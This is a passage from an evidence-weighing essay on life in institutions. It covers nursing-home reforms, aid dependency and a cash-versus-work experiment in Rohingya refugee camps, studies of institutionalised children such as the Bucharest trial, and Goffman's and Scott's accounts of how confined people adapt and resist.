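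More recent figures are impressive, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the small houses themselves. *Analysis of Green House Home Performance* (Andersen, DeVries and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 sites that include Green Houses with all other American nursing homes. On the government's rating for quality measures, 68 per cent of the Green House sites received four or five stars, against 49 per cent of the other homes. The Green House sites also provided 56 per cent more nurse-aide time than the national average. An aide with that much more time can wait while a resident buttons a blouse, so some of the benefit may come from staffing. The abstract doesn't mention matching sites by wealth, location or type of owner.

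*New Evidence on the Green House Model of Nursing Home Care* (2016), which draws on interviews and observations in 28 Green Houses, found that some departed from the model's design.

#### Wider evidence on reform

Other attempts to make care more personal have also had mixed results. Clemens and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of what affects residents' social connection. Of the nine that tested a philosophy of care, only three reported a statistically significant benefit. Neither of two studies found that a private room affected residents' relationships or social engagement.

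Only nine of the 45 studies measured social connection by residents' own reports. The others relied on sources such as staff assessments and counts of activities, which may miss loneliness. For example, a woman who attends bingo every afternoon because an aide wheels her there will look well connected even if she is lonely.

Staff ratings are also harder to interpret when the staff are part of the reform. *Models of Care and Interventions to Improve Person‐Centred Care for Older People* (Udkunta, Efstathiou and Guo, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and concluded that person-centred care could improve residents' quality of life and autonomy. One of the studies tested a 14-month education programme in Australia, Norway and Sweden. Residents' thriving scores rose, with a significant effect among men, but staff did the scoring, and their training may have inclined them to see improvement.

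The best available estimate of person-centered care's effect on depression in people with dementia is almost exactly zero. *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia* pooled six studies and found no difference from usual care. The results for agitation changed depending on which studies were included.

The Green House evidence gives some reason to think that a different kind of home can improve residents' lives, especially if staff have more time and residents have more control. The evidence that reform reduces loneliness is much weaker. It is plausible that reform helps less with loneliness, since a new kitchen and a flexible breakfast can give a resident more control over part of her day but can't replace her husband or the friends she has outlived.

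### Dread from outside and reports from inside

In SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill hospital patients, many said they would rather die than live permanently in a nursing home (Mattimore et al., 1997). These patients were much closer to facing that decision than healthy people answering a survey, but most were still predicting what life in a home would be like.

European surveys show a milder aversion. *Choosing care homes as the least preferred place to die* reports on telephone interviews with 9,344 adults in seven countries. Care homes were the most common answer for the least preferred place in the Netherlands (41.5 per cent) and in Italy and Spain (36.7 per cent each). The question was about where to die, though, and somebody who wants to die at home might still accept several years in a care home first.

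Residents' own reports are less extreme, though still not cheerful. Gardiner and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea in which care-home residents reported lower quality of life and less happiness than older people living in the community. Some of that difference must come from illness and disability. In *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, a comparison of facilities in Poland and Slovakia, residents who could do more for themselves were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. Being less happy than people in the community is also very different from wanting to die, and these studies did not ask residents whether they would rather die.

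Time's article on Fir Lane describes Charles Fournier, a former army sergeant who used to swear he would kill himself before he let anyone put him in a nursing home. After two strokes, he chose to live at Fir Lane. He had run nursing homes himself and said the ones he had worked in were like warehouses, so his earlier dread was informed. He may have changed his mind because Fir Lane was better, because the strokes had left him with worse alternatives, or because he had been wrong about how he would feel.

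Residents may also learn to expect less. *Interrater Agreement Between Resident‐Self Assessments and Proxy Rated Assessments* cites Norwegian-led research in which residents said they were thriving, but in a different way from before, having adjusted their expectations to what was possible in the home. Unlike outsiders, who compare the home with the life they have now, residents compare it with the life still open to them. A resident saying she is content is good evidence that she doesn't find her life worse than death, but she might still choose to live in her old home if she could manage there.

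Studies of nursing home residents often miss the people whose answers would matter most, because many exclude residents with severe dementia and other residents die before researchers reach them. *Everyday Life and Social Contacts of Dementia and Non-Dementia Residents* cites research in which most residents rated choice and control over everyday life as very important but were dissatisfied with how much they had.

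## Aid dependency and enforced idleness in refugee camps

Unlike nursing-home residents, who get help because they can no longer manage alone, many refugees in camps are healthy adults who could earn a living. The host government forbids them to take jobs or to leave the camp without permission. This is enforced idleness, in which other people support them and also bar them from work or other useful activity.

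Aid dependency and enforced idleness can last for many years. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, calls a refugee situation protracted when people have been in exile for at least five years with no immediate prospect of a durable solution, such as returning home safely or settling permanently elsewhere. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that about 25 million people were in that position at the end of 2025, or 70 per cent of the 35.6 million refugees and others under UNHCR's mandate. These figures exclude the 6 million Palestinian refugees who come under a separate agency. Few of the 25 million can expect a durable solution soon. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025, but only 81,800 arrived in a new country through resettlement or sponsorship.

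Forced Migration Review's *From a critique of camps to better forms of aid* notes that most displaced people live outside camps.

### How well camps provide

The big camps in Bangladesh and Kenya are not good places to study the effects of idleness alone, because not everyone there has enough to eat.

About 1.2 million Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, live in camps in Bangladesh. In 2023 the World Food Programme (WFP) ran short of donations and cut the refugees' monthly food ration from $12 to $8 per person. By that November, 90 per cent of residents could not afford an adequate diet and 15 per cent of children were acutely malnourished, according to Associated Press' *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026). WFP restored the $12 ration in 2024. In March 2025 it warned that it might have to halve the ration, according to TRT World's *UN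 pleads for urgent funding to prevent ration cuts for Rohingya refugees*, but a year later residents were still getting $12 a month.

In April 2026, WFP divided households into three tiers, which receive $12, $10 or $7 per person. The Straits Times' *UN looks to boost food security for Rohingya in Bangladesh* gives the shares as 33, 50 and 17 per cent. The Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset's *Ruoka-apu vähenee Cox's Bazarin rohingya-leireillä* puts nearly 70 per cent of families in the lowest tier, so the number on $7 is uncertain. WFP denies that this is a ration cut, because it calculates that even $7 buys 2,100 calories a day, the recommended minimum in emergencies. The Bangladeshi commissioner responsible for the refugees says it is a cut. A family can reach the calorie minimum and still have no money left for medicine, and some families sell part of their food to buy it.

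In early 2026, about two-thirds of the residents of Kenya's main refugee settlements, Dadaab, Kakuma and Kalobeyei, faced crisis-level hunger or worse, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Faces Severe Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Crisis Across ASAL Counties*.

People in these camps are poor and often hungry as well as idle, and either deprivation or idleness could make them miserable. To isolate the effect of idleness, a study has to compare people who are equally well provided for, which surveys of camp life can rarely do.

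### What "dependency" can mean

Mohammed Dullah, a Rohingya refugee with a household of nine, told Kansan Uutiset that his family used to manage on aid and his odd jobs. When their aid fell, his 15-year-old son left school to work in a market for about 6,000 taka (€43) a month. Dullah said nobody could expect refugees to support themselves while the law forbids them to work.

This family could not eat properly without aid. Its members have not lost the will to act, since even the schoolboy has found a job, but Bangladesh bars Rohingya from formal employment. People often use "dependency" to mean needing aid, losing the will to act, or being barred from work, though the remedies differ. A work permit would help a family that relies on aid because of the law, but it would do little for someone who no longer wanted to work.

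Limits on movement can have much the same effect as a ban on work. Sudanese refugees in South Sudan's Wedweil camp need official permission to go out, which keeps them from jobs elsewhere, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudanese Refugees in South Sudan and Uganda Face Worsening Humanitarian Crisis* (2026). Each gets the equivalent of about $10 a month. A refugee journalist there said that some young people leave on foot anyway, and that many would rather go back to a country at war than stay. By contrast, some Japanese Americans were reluctant to leave their wartime camps when the camps closed.

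### The dependency syndrome

Aid agencies have used the term "dependency syndrome" for a supposed tendency of refugees on long-term aid to become passive and stop trying to support themselves. Psychiatrists made much the same claim about long-stay patients.

The anthropologist Barbara Harrell-Bond was one of the first people to study aid from the refugees' side. In *Imposing Aid* (1986), she examined the emergency programme for Ugandans who had fled into southern Sudan. The research included interviews with 6,000 households, some in camps and a larger number settled outside them without aid. The book severely criticises UNHCR and the charities that worked with it.

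In a later essay, *L'esperienza dei rifugiati in quanto beneficiari d'aiuto*, Harrell-Bond asks whether the way helpers hand out aid may itself weaken people's ability to cope. On this view, the problem is how helpers treat refugees, not the refugees' character or the food itself. Baltes makes a similar argument about nursing-home aides, and a trial that retrained aides gives it some support. A comparison of refugees inside and outside camps is weaker evidence, because households that settle on their own may have started with more money or better contacts.

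Others doubted that a dependency syndrome existed. Kibreab (1993), in *The myth of dependency among camp refugees in Somalia 1979–1989*, found little evidence of one and argued that aid agencies had relied on stereotypes and paid too little attention to how few opportunities the refugees had. *In Limbo*, a study of 130,000 Somalis in their second decade at Dadaab, likewise attributes their reliance on aid to the lack of any other livelihood. Refugees there were dismayed at having to depend on aid and felt they had lost some of their self-worth, which suggests that they still cared about supporting themselves.

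Forced Migration Review's *Prolonged stay in a refugee camp*, a first-hand account of camp life, holds that "real or simulated dependency" inevitably comes with a long stay. It describes refugees who hang around the camp offices clamouring for goods and jobs, and traders who boast that they could manage without aid but worry whenever a food item disappears from the ration. These people rely on aid, but those who clamour for jobs are not apathetic, and looking needy is a sensible strategy if aid goes to people who look needy.

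Idleness may do harm even when it doesn't make people passive. USCRI's *Warehousing Refugees* (2021), an essay from an American refugee organisation, quotes UNHCR documents that link idleness in camps to violence. It adds that domestic violence was notably worse in Kakuma than in the parts of southern Sudan most of the camp's residents came from. According to the essay, camp life deprives men of the functions that gave them authority, while women keep their traditional roles. The two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that idleness caused the violence. But if men's loss of these functions does explain it, they should gain more than women from being given something to do.

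### An experiment with work and cash

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Rohingya camps. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, wanted to know whether a job improves people's lives apart from the money it brings. They recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, none of whom had worked in the previous fortnight. Over two months from late 2019 they compared three groups:

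- 415 people did paid work for an average of three days a week, at 150 taka a day, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week;
- 165 people did no work but received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey;
- 165 people, the control group, answered the same survey for 50 taka ($0.60).

The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks of the camps, so immediate neighbours were in the same group. The money was a lot by local standards. It probably at least doubled what a person could consume in a week, and average savings at the start were only 195 taka.

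The job was to walk round the block four times a day and record what 15 neighbours were doing, by making tally marks under pictures of activities such as cooking, praying or sitting idle. It took about two and a half hours each working day and required no reading. The researchers told workers that better information about how refugees spent their time would help charities provide services. The researchers checked the sheets every week and could dock pay for bad work.

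The table gives the change in each measure compared with the control group, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Higher figures are always better, so a positive figure for depression means less depression.

| Measure | Work | Equal cash |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 |
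| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Combined index | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Work improved the combined index almost four times as much as cash did, and the effect of cash was too small to distinguish from zero. The workers also reported feeling ill on fewer days and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Those tests matter because participants who wanted to please the researchers could exaggerate their happiness more easily than they could remember more digits.

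Life satisfaction is the exception, because cash raised it nearly as much as work did, and the small difference could be due to chance. A survey that measured only life satisfaction would have missed most of what the job added.

Roughly three-quarters of workers had some depression, compared with 84 per cent of the control group, a difference of ten percentage points. Hussam and colleagues also report a five-point fall in moderate or severe depression, but the confidence interval includes zero.

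#### Working for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week. Each person stated the lowest wage they would accept, and a random draw set the wage, so nobody could gain by bluffing. About 70 per cent of the workers were willing to do the week for no pay. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, about as much as participants had in savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most of them, or 55 per cent of all the workers, turned it down. The paper is inconsistent about these shares, and its published abstract gives the share willing to forgo cash to work unpaid as 66 per cent. On either figure, at least half the workers gave up a meaningful sum to keep a dull clerical job.

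The researchers had told workers that their work would not lead to a paid job, though they might have hoped it would. A random half of participants received a certificate to show employers, but it made no difference to how workers felt. Six weeks later, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have found a job or to expect one.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with a general dependency syndrome. Everyone who was offered the job took it, and in every week at least 98 per cent completed the work. But the researchers had recruited only people who said they were willing to work for two months, so the study would have excluded anyone who had given up on work. Most of the refugees had also been in Bangladesh for only about two years, so we can learn little from the results about people who have spent 20 years in a camp.

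#### Which part of the job helped

Because pay was equal and assignment was random, the experiment isolates the effect of having this job from the effect of its wages. But a job combines many things, and the researchers could vary few of them separately.

Structured time doesn't seem to have been the main benefit of the work. Some workers got a calendar showing all their working days in advance, while others learned their schedule week by week, and the two groups did equally well. Social contact doesn't explain much either. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, a difference that could be due to chance, and the extra conversations came on days when they were not working.

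Relief from boredom may not explain the workers' gains. People who had been idlest before the study gained no more than the others, and workers reported spending their time much as the cash group did. Wing and Brown's patients did improve as they spent less time doing nothing, but the refugees' days were less empty than theirs. A typical man in the sample spent two and a half hours a day completely idle, but also three hours socialising and an hour and a half praying.

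Feeling useful to one's family is the strongest candidate for explaining why work helped more than cash. Participants ranked themselves from 1 to 10 against the family member who contributed most, and workers placed themselves higher than the cash group did. The pattern was clearest among men. Work reduced men's depression by 0.28 standard deviations, while cash had no effect on it, and men who got cash tended to rank themselves lower in the family than before. Women benefited modestly from either. This fits the idea that camps take away men's role as providers, but the difference between the sexes could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

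Participants knew about all three groups and saw the random draw that assigned them to one. Some who got only cash may have been disappointed to miss out on a job, which would make work look better by comparison.

It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. Workers' wellbeing was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower for each day since they had last worked, which suggests that the effect wore off quickly. Yet six weeks after the job ended, former workers still reported greater wellbeing and less stress than the control group. Neither finding shows how people would feel after five years in a job counting their neighbours. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that the job was part-time, not physically heavy and supervised by a kind employer.

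### Depression and earlier trauma

At the start of the experiment, 78 per cent of participants counted as depressed on a standard screening questionnaire, and 38 per cent had moderate or severe symptoms. The study included only working-age people with no recent work, so these are not rates for the camps as a whole. Nor are they rates of diagnosed depression.

Camp life cannot be the only cause of the refugees' depression. Most had fled massacres in 2017, and many had lost relatives. To put the job's effect in perspective, Hussam and colleagues compared participants who had lost someone close in the violence with those who had not. The bereaved were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed, a slightly larger difference than the 0.24 reduction from the job. Bereavement probably accounts for most of that difference, because the two groups were otherwise similar and the killing had been indiscriminate.

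A few hours of work a week therefore made about as much difference as not having lost a family member. This does not show that lack of work caused as much of the depression as the violence did, because bereavement is only one part of what these people went through, and a treatment can relieve a condition without removing its cause. Participants who had no work in the previous month were 14 percentage points more likely to be depressed than the rest, but depression may also have made it harder for them to find work.

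Trauma and camp conditions may also interact. People who had been exposed to deaths in Myanmar seemed to gain more from the job than others did. If so, it would be a mistake to divide their depression into a share due to the past and a share due to the camp.

### Kakuma, Kalobeyei and the right to work

The experiment gave refugees a job but left the restrictions on them in place. Comparing Kakuma and Kalobeyei, in north-west Kenya, can show what happens when a camp itself allows more independence. Kakuma, the older camp, had 323,285 refugees in June 2026, according to The Standard's *3.6 million Kenyans face hunger as malnutrition cases rise*. Kalobeyei is a nearby settlement whose planners gave residents more scope for self-reliance.

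That scope did not protect Kalobeyei from the hunger of early 2026. Food-security analysts classed both places, along with Dadaab, as an emergency. The classification is too coarse to show that the two were equally badly off, and residents of Kalobeyei might still have eaten somewhat better or felt more in charge of their lives. But permission to farm or trade was worth much less once drought had ruined crops and pasture across the region, food prices had soared and the neighbours had no money.

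Refugees in Kenya can earn at least some money openly. In *The Road to Dadaab*, Ka describes refugee women there who grow okra and other vegetables, eat some and sell the rest. One said their families no longer had to rely entirely on food aid. Ka runs WFP's operations in Kenya, which support such farms, so this is probably one of the better examples.

Bangladesh is stricter. Rohingya still had no legal right to work there in April 2026, although government guidance lets charities engage refugees as volunteers or in cash-for-work schemes inside the camps, which allowed the experiment to go ahead. Some find informal jobs outside, but risk being stopped at military checkpoints. WFP's new ration tiers are poorly suited to the work ban, because the households that get the smallest ration include those with able-bodied men and no disabled members, and those men would be best able to earn a living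 if the law allowed it.

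## Children raised with provision but without responsive care

Nearly all the refugees in the Rohingya employment experiment had grown up in families before they were confined to a camp. A child who enters an institution as a baby has no earlier life to draw on and has to learn to talk, play and trust people there.

A child may be warm, clean and well fed but lack responsive care, in which the same person, over time, notices and answers the child's signals. A mother gives responsive care when she hears her baby cry, works out that he is cold rather than hungry, and picks him up. A baby who gets this care usually forms an attachment, a lasting bond with a particular person whom he looks for when frightened or hurt.

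Even kind staff find it hard to give responsive care in an institution. Suppose one nurse has eight babies who each need six 20-minute feeds a day. Feeding alone would take her 16 hours. She and her colleagues can manage only by keeping to a timetable, so a baby who cries at the wrong time gets no answer. When her shift ends, someone who knows him less well takes over. Few people talk to him, and he learns that crying makes little difference.

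*Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes many institutions as having rigid schedules, many children per caregiver and long periods when children are alone. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites research that found disorganised attachment, in which a child has no consistent way of seeking comfort, in 60 per cent of institutionalised children, compared with 15 to 24 per cent of other children.

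### Spitz's foundling home and prison nursery

Early twentieth-century doctors mostly blamed germs and a lack of breast milk when babies died in institutions. *What Do Babies Need to Thrive?* (Rowold, 2018) describes how the German paediatrician Arthur Schlossmann combined strict hygiene with wet nurses. When he arrived in Düsseldorf, the local orphanage had an infant mortality rate of 71.5 per cent. At the infant hospital he founded in the city, the rate between 1907 and 1912 was 16.8 per cent. Schlossmann thought he had solved the problem of raising babies in institutions.

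In the early 1930s Hildegard Durfee and Käthe Wolf, two psychologists trained in Vienna, tested the development of babies in institutions as well as their health. They found that strict hygiene led to monotonous days with few toys and little company. Babies did best where their mothers were present.

The psychoanalyst René Spitz made this idea famous in *Hospitalism* (1945), a study that Wolf also worked on. He compared babies in a foundling home with babies in a prison nursery, where their imprisoned mothers looked after them. The study also included two smaller groups of babies who lived with their parents. The table gives each group's average developmental quotient, a score on which 100 is normal for a baby's age.

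| Where the babies lived | First four months | Last four months of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional families in a city | 133 | 131 |
| Families in a poor fishing village | 107 | 108 |
| Prison nursery | 101.5 | 105 |
| Foundling home | 124 | 72 |

The babies in the prison nursery developed normally, so confinement alone doesn't seem to stop a baby developing in the first year. Spitz blamed the foundlings' decline on the loss of maternal care. Each had only what he called "an eighth of a nurse", because they shared her with seven others.

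The foundling home and the nursery differed in much more than who looked after the babies. Rowold places the home in Mexico and the nursery in upstate New York. *Of monkeys and men* (van Rosmalen, van der Horst and van der Veer, 2012) adds that the foundlings had hardly any toys, never left their cots and could see only the ceiling. Their decline began at weaning, when their contact with adults fell sharply, but their food changed then too. A measles epidemic killed 23 children in the home, and illness could have set back some of the survivors.

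Spitz's record-keeping was poor too. The psychologist Samuel Pinneau found many errors and inconsistencies in Spitz's papers, and van Rosmalen and colleagues advise readers to distrust all the numbers. Spitz put the foundling sample at 61 children in his first article but at 91 in his follow-up. He had described the nursery children as lively and sociable, yet in 1949 he and Wolf reported that about 100 of 170 infants there rocked themselves, and they blamed inconsistent mothering.

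A later observation in the same nursery is better evidence, because the building, food and hygiene stayed the same while some of the mothers were away for up to four months. Spitz and Wolf observed 123 babies, of whom 19 became tearful and then withdrawn, lost their appetites and slept badly. Another 26 had milder symptoms. They recovered quickly when their mothers returned. Spitz claimed that developmental scores rose spectacularly within 12 hours, which suggests that the earlier low scores partly reflected misery rather than lost ability.

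### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Researchers after Spitz often compared children who left institutions at different ages. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that those adopted later generally had lower IQs and coped less well with everyday life. But adoptive parents may prefer healthy, alert babies, in which case the children who stay longest will do worst even if the institution does no harm.

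The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care or usual care at random. In 2001 the researchers screened 187 young children in all six of the city's institutions for that age group and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes and fetal alcohol syndrome. The remaining 136 were 6 to 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat. They placed 68 children with foster families and left the other 68 in care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

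The two groups were similar in age, size and development at the start. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that the project paid the foster parents a salary and gave them support from social workers. The project also recruited 72 children of the same ages who had always lived with their families.

The researchers assessed the children repeatedly until they were 16 to 18. Foster care improved their growth and cognition and made psychiatric symptoms less severe. In a summary of the results for Vanderbilt University, Somers reports that the largest effects were on IQ and on disorders of attachment and social relatedness, and that the benefits remained stable into adolescence. A child with such a disorder may not seek comfort from anyone, or may wander off with a stranger as readily as with a caregiver.

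Humphreys, King and colleagues found in *Foster Care Leads to Sustained Cognitive Gains Following Severe Early Deprivation* that, at 18, the foster-care group scored 9 IQ points higher on average than the care-as-usual group. This is 0.6 standard deviations, so if scores follow the usual bell curve, an average member of the foster-care group would outscore about 73 per cent of the other group. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster-care group were also less irritable as teenagers.

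These figures probably understate the benefit of leaving an institution. The researchers let children in either group move elsewhere, and many of those in care as usual later returned to their parents or moved to adoptive families or new government foster homes. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers still counted every child in their originally assigned group, so the care-as-usual group includes children who spent years in families.

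The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from responsive care. The researchers designed the foster care to improve relationships rather than IQ, so the gain in IQ suggests that responsive care contributed. But a foster home also offers more conversation, more varied things to play with and trips to the shops, any of which might help a toddler learn.

The foster children did not recover completely. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that their cognitive scores in early childhood were still significantly below those of children who had never lived in an institution. The latest follow-up, at an average age of 22.6, found a higher body mass index in the foster-care group. This might reflect better growth or a health risk, so foster care may not improve every outcome.

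*Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, an independent review, found "some concerns" about bias in each of the six reports it examined from the trial. Caregivers knew whether they were providing foster care, for instance, so their ratings of children's behaviour are less trustworthy than IQ tests.

#### The role of age

In early results from Bucharest, published by Nelson and colleagues in *Science* in 2007, the children who were youngest when they joined foster families made the largest cognitive gains. However, the study randomly assigned only whether a child went to a foster family, not the age at which the child went. Most of the older children had also spent longer in an institution, so their smaller gains might be due to their age or to the length of the deprivation.

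Children adopted from Romanian orphanages by British families show a similar pattern. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had markedly worse cognition and mental health, even as young adults.

One explanation is that infancy contains sensitive periods. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* defines them as limited windows in which experience has unusually strong and lasting effects on the brain. On this theory, the same deprivation may do much less damage to someone who experiences it later in life.

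The findings on IQ, physical growth and the ability to form attachments therefore concern early development and should not be applied to adults, though they would matter for anyone born into custody. An adult who enters an institution has already learned to talk and to love people. Long-term prisoners mostly showed no serious cognitive decline, and they most minded being apart from people they were attached to.

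#### The ethics of the trial

By 2001 researchers had been warning for more than half a century that institutions harm babies, so it is fair to ask why this team left half of the children in them. Two of the trial's researchers, Lucy King and Kathryn Humphreys, were asked about its ethics on AJP Audio (2023), the podcast of an American psychiatric journal.

The best defence of assigning the children by lot is that Bucharest had hardly any foster care when the study began. The project created the places, and without it most of the 68 foster children would probably have stayed in institutions. Drawing lots is a fair way to share out places when there are too few for everyone. The researchers did not stop any child in the other group from leaving when a family became available.

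This answers the charge that the trial took something away from the control group, but not whether some of the money spent on research could have paid for more foster homes instead. The evidence did help other children. *Science Into Policy for the Benefit of Children*, an editorial on the trial, says Romanian child-care policy is unrecognisable from what it was before the trial, and gives rigorous science much of the credit.

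### Changing care inside the institution

If rotating staff and large groups cause much of the harm, children should improve when an institution changes these conditions, even if none of them move to a family. The St. Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team (2008) tested this in three Russian homes for babies and young children. In the first, the team trained the caregivers and reorganised their work so that each child lived in a smaller group with the same few adults and no longer moved periodically to a new group. In the second, the team only trained the caregivers, and in the third it changed nothing.

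Children in the reorganised home improved most, in physical growth as well as in mental and social development, although the reforms changed staffing rather than diet. Training alone achieved less, presumably because caregivers who have learned to respond to babies still need time with them. Any other difference between the homes could have affected the results, as with the two floors in Langer and Rodin's nursing home.

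*A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children Ages 6–12* (Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues, 2009) cites similar findings from Romania, in which attachment disorders were less common when each caregiver had fewer children.

The broadest review is a 2020 meta-analysis by van IJzendoorn and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. *Child mental health after institutional care in Azerbaijan* summarises it as finding that longer stays predicted larger developmental delays, with moderately large effects across all the areas studied. This link could also arise if children with smaller delays were adopted sooner, but the Bucharest trial makes it much more credible that institutions cause such delays in infants, at least where they resemble those in Romania.

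### Communal sleeping on the kibbutz

Not all group care is neglectful. On many Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), babies used to sleep together in a children's house. They saw their devoted parents every day and had regular caregivers. At night, however, a few watchwomen looked after many children, and the watchwomen changed often enough that a baby who woke might not know the one who came.

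Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) compared these babies with kibbutz babies who had similar group care during the day but slept at home. Those who slept communally were less often securely attached to their mothers, meaning that fewer readily turned to them for comfort after a short separation. This suggests that unreliable care at night can affect a child's attachment even if care during the day is good.

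Nobody assigned families at random, so kibbutzim that had given up communal sleeping may have differed in other ways. Insecure attachment is also common among children raised at home and is not a disorder. The kibbutz babies did not have the severe delays of children in Romanian institutions, so a partial lack of responsive care seems to do much less harm than an almost complete lack.

### Orphanages in five poorer countries

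The study by Whetten and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that institutions are always worse than families. It covered 1,357 children in 83 institutions and 1,480 orphaned or abandoned children living in the community, across Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers randomly sampled institutions from lists they had compiled in each area, and included many small local homes that earlier studies would have missed.

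The children in institutions did at least as well as those in the community on every measure. Caregivers reported that 20 per cent of the children in institutions had recently had a fever, cough or diarrhoea, compared with 41 per cent of those in the community. The children in institutions also scored slightly higher on tests of reasoning and memory and had slightly fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties. The two groups were about equally tall for their age. The type of setting explained no more than 7 per cent of the variation in any outcome, and most of the variation was between children living in the same place.

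These results don't contradict the Bucharest trial, because most of the children had probably spent their infancy in a family. They were 6 to 12 years old, and only 5 per cent had entered their institution before the age of two, while three-quarters had entered at five or older. Whetten and colleagues did not record why the children had entered, and children whom relatives sent to an orphanage may have differed from those they kept. The families were also often very poor, so an orphanage could match them without being a good place to grow up.

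The institutions were also unusual. Half had no more than about nine children per caregiver, and 37 per cent of the caregivers interviewed reported working 168 hours a week, which means they lived there. A child in such a home could get to know one adult well, but the study did not measure how responsively that adult behaved.

Three years into the project, *Factors affecting the psychosocial well-being of orphan and separated children* looked more directly at care, using data on 2,013 of the children. All four aspects of care quality it examined predicted the children's psychosocial wellbeing. When the quality of care was similar, it made almost no difference whether they lived in an institution or with a family.

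## Everyday resistance when revolt is hopeless

Confined adults have more options than a baby whose crying brings nobody, even if they have no realistic chance of escaping or overthrowing the people in charge. They can hide things, trade, complain, or pretend to agree.

### Underlife at Goffman's hospital

Goffman distinguished two ways of fitting into an organisation. In a primary adjustment, a member does what the organisation requires, under the conditions it sets. In a secondary adjustment, he habitually uses unauthorised means, pursues unauthorised ends, or both, and so gets around the organisation's assumptions about what he should do and who he should be. A patient who works in the hospital kitchen because staff assigned him there has made a primary adjustment. If he also smuggles out food for a friend, he has made a secondary one. Goffman called the full set of secondary adjustments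 in an institution its underlife, and compared it to the underworld of a city.

Some of the underlife at St. Elizabeths was ordinary. Patients washed clothes in the bathroom sink and dried them on the radiators, although laundry was officially the hospital's job. They also sought out what Goffman called free places, where staff exercised less authority than usual. Some went there only to escape the staff and the noise of the wards, and Goffman found the mood there much more relaxed than on some wards.

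Inmates sometimes defied staff as a group. Goffman lists chanting, booing, banging trays and refusing food together. A noisy crowd is harder for staff to deal with than one inmate, because punishments work best against offenders they can identify. But he thought strikes and uprisings were rare, because inmates often could not trust each other. Two or three psychiatric patients might keep a secret, but anything a whole ward knew tended to reach an attendant.

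### Five ways of adapting

*Asylums* describes five ways people adapt to a total institution. The same person may use several of them, at different times or together.

An inmate in withdrawal stops paying attention to almost everything except events immediately around his body. This may protect him from a life he can't bear, but he loses most of what was still available to him. Goffman thought withdrawal was often irreversible in practice, because institutions had too few resources to draw people out of it.

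An intransigent inmate openly refuses to cooperate. This can keep his morale high, but he has to think about the institution constantly to keep rejecting it. Staff may become equally preoccupied with breaking him, through solitary confinement or, in some hospitals, electric shocks. Intransigence is usually a temporary, early phase.

Colonisation means treating the small part of the world available inside as if it were the whole, and building a stable, fairly contented life from it. Samuel, the patient in Northern Ireland who refused to leave his hospital, seems to have done this. Other inmates may accuse a colonised man of having found a home, so he may have to hide his contentment. Some colonised inmates get into trouble just before their release so they can stay without admitting they want to. Staff who make an institution more bearable may therefore make people more reluctant to leave.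 Jones and Fowles describe colonisation as paying lip service to the system, but Goffman's colonised inmate is at least partly satisfied.

In conversion, an inmate accepts the official view of himself, or appears to, and tries to be the perfect inmate. Some long-stay psychiatric patients copied the attendants' clothes and manner and helped control other patients, sometimes more strictly than the attendants did. Conversion can bring approval and a sense of purpose. Jones and Fowles call it "a kind of personal extinction". That seems too sweeping, since a prisoner who agrees that he should stop taking heroin may be right.

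Goffman thought that most inmates in most institutions did what some of them called "playing it cool". They combined secondary adjustments, conversion, colonisation and loyalty to other inmates, depending on what was safest. They agreed when friends criticised the staff, but were polite when alone with an officer. They aimed to get out without physical or psychological damage.

Some people hardly need to adapt. Patients who had grown up in orphanages and reformatories already knew how to live in a hospital, and strong religious or political beliefs protected others. Goffman gave no counts for any of this, so his claim about what most inmates do is only an impression.

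### Obedience as a performance

The American political scientist James Scott similarly argued in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of a Malaysian village, that peasants seldom rebel because rebellion is so dangerous. Instead they work slowly, steal small amounts, pretend not to understand and damage property when nobody is looking.

In a later book, Scott called what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say and do out of sight the hidden transcript. As Crewe explains in *Power, Adaptation and Resistance in a Late-Modern Men's Prison* (2007), Scott thought that people who see no chance of overthrowing their rulers have good reason to negotiate in the rulers' terms. A prisoner who tells the parole board that prison has changed him may mean it, or he may be saying what he thinks the board wants to hear, and no one can tell which from his words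 alone.

Psychiatric patients could have the same incentive. Goffman cites the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who concluded from a study of discharged patients that many had got out by learning not to show their symptoms.

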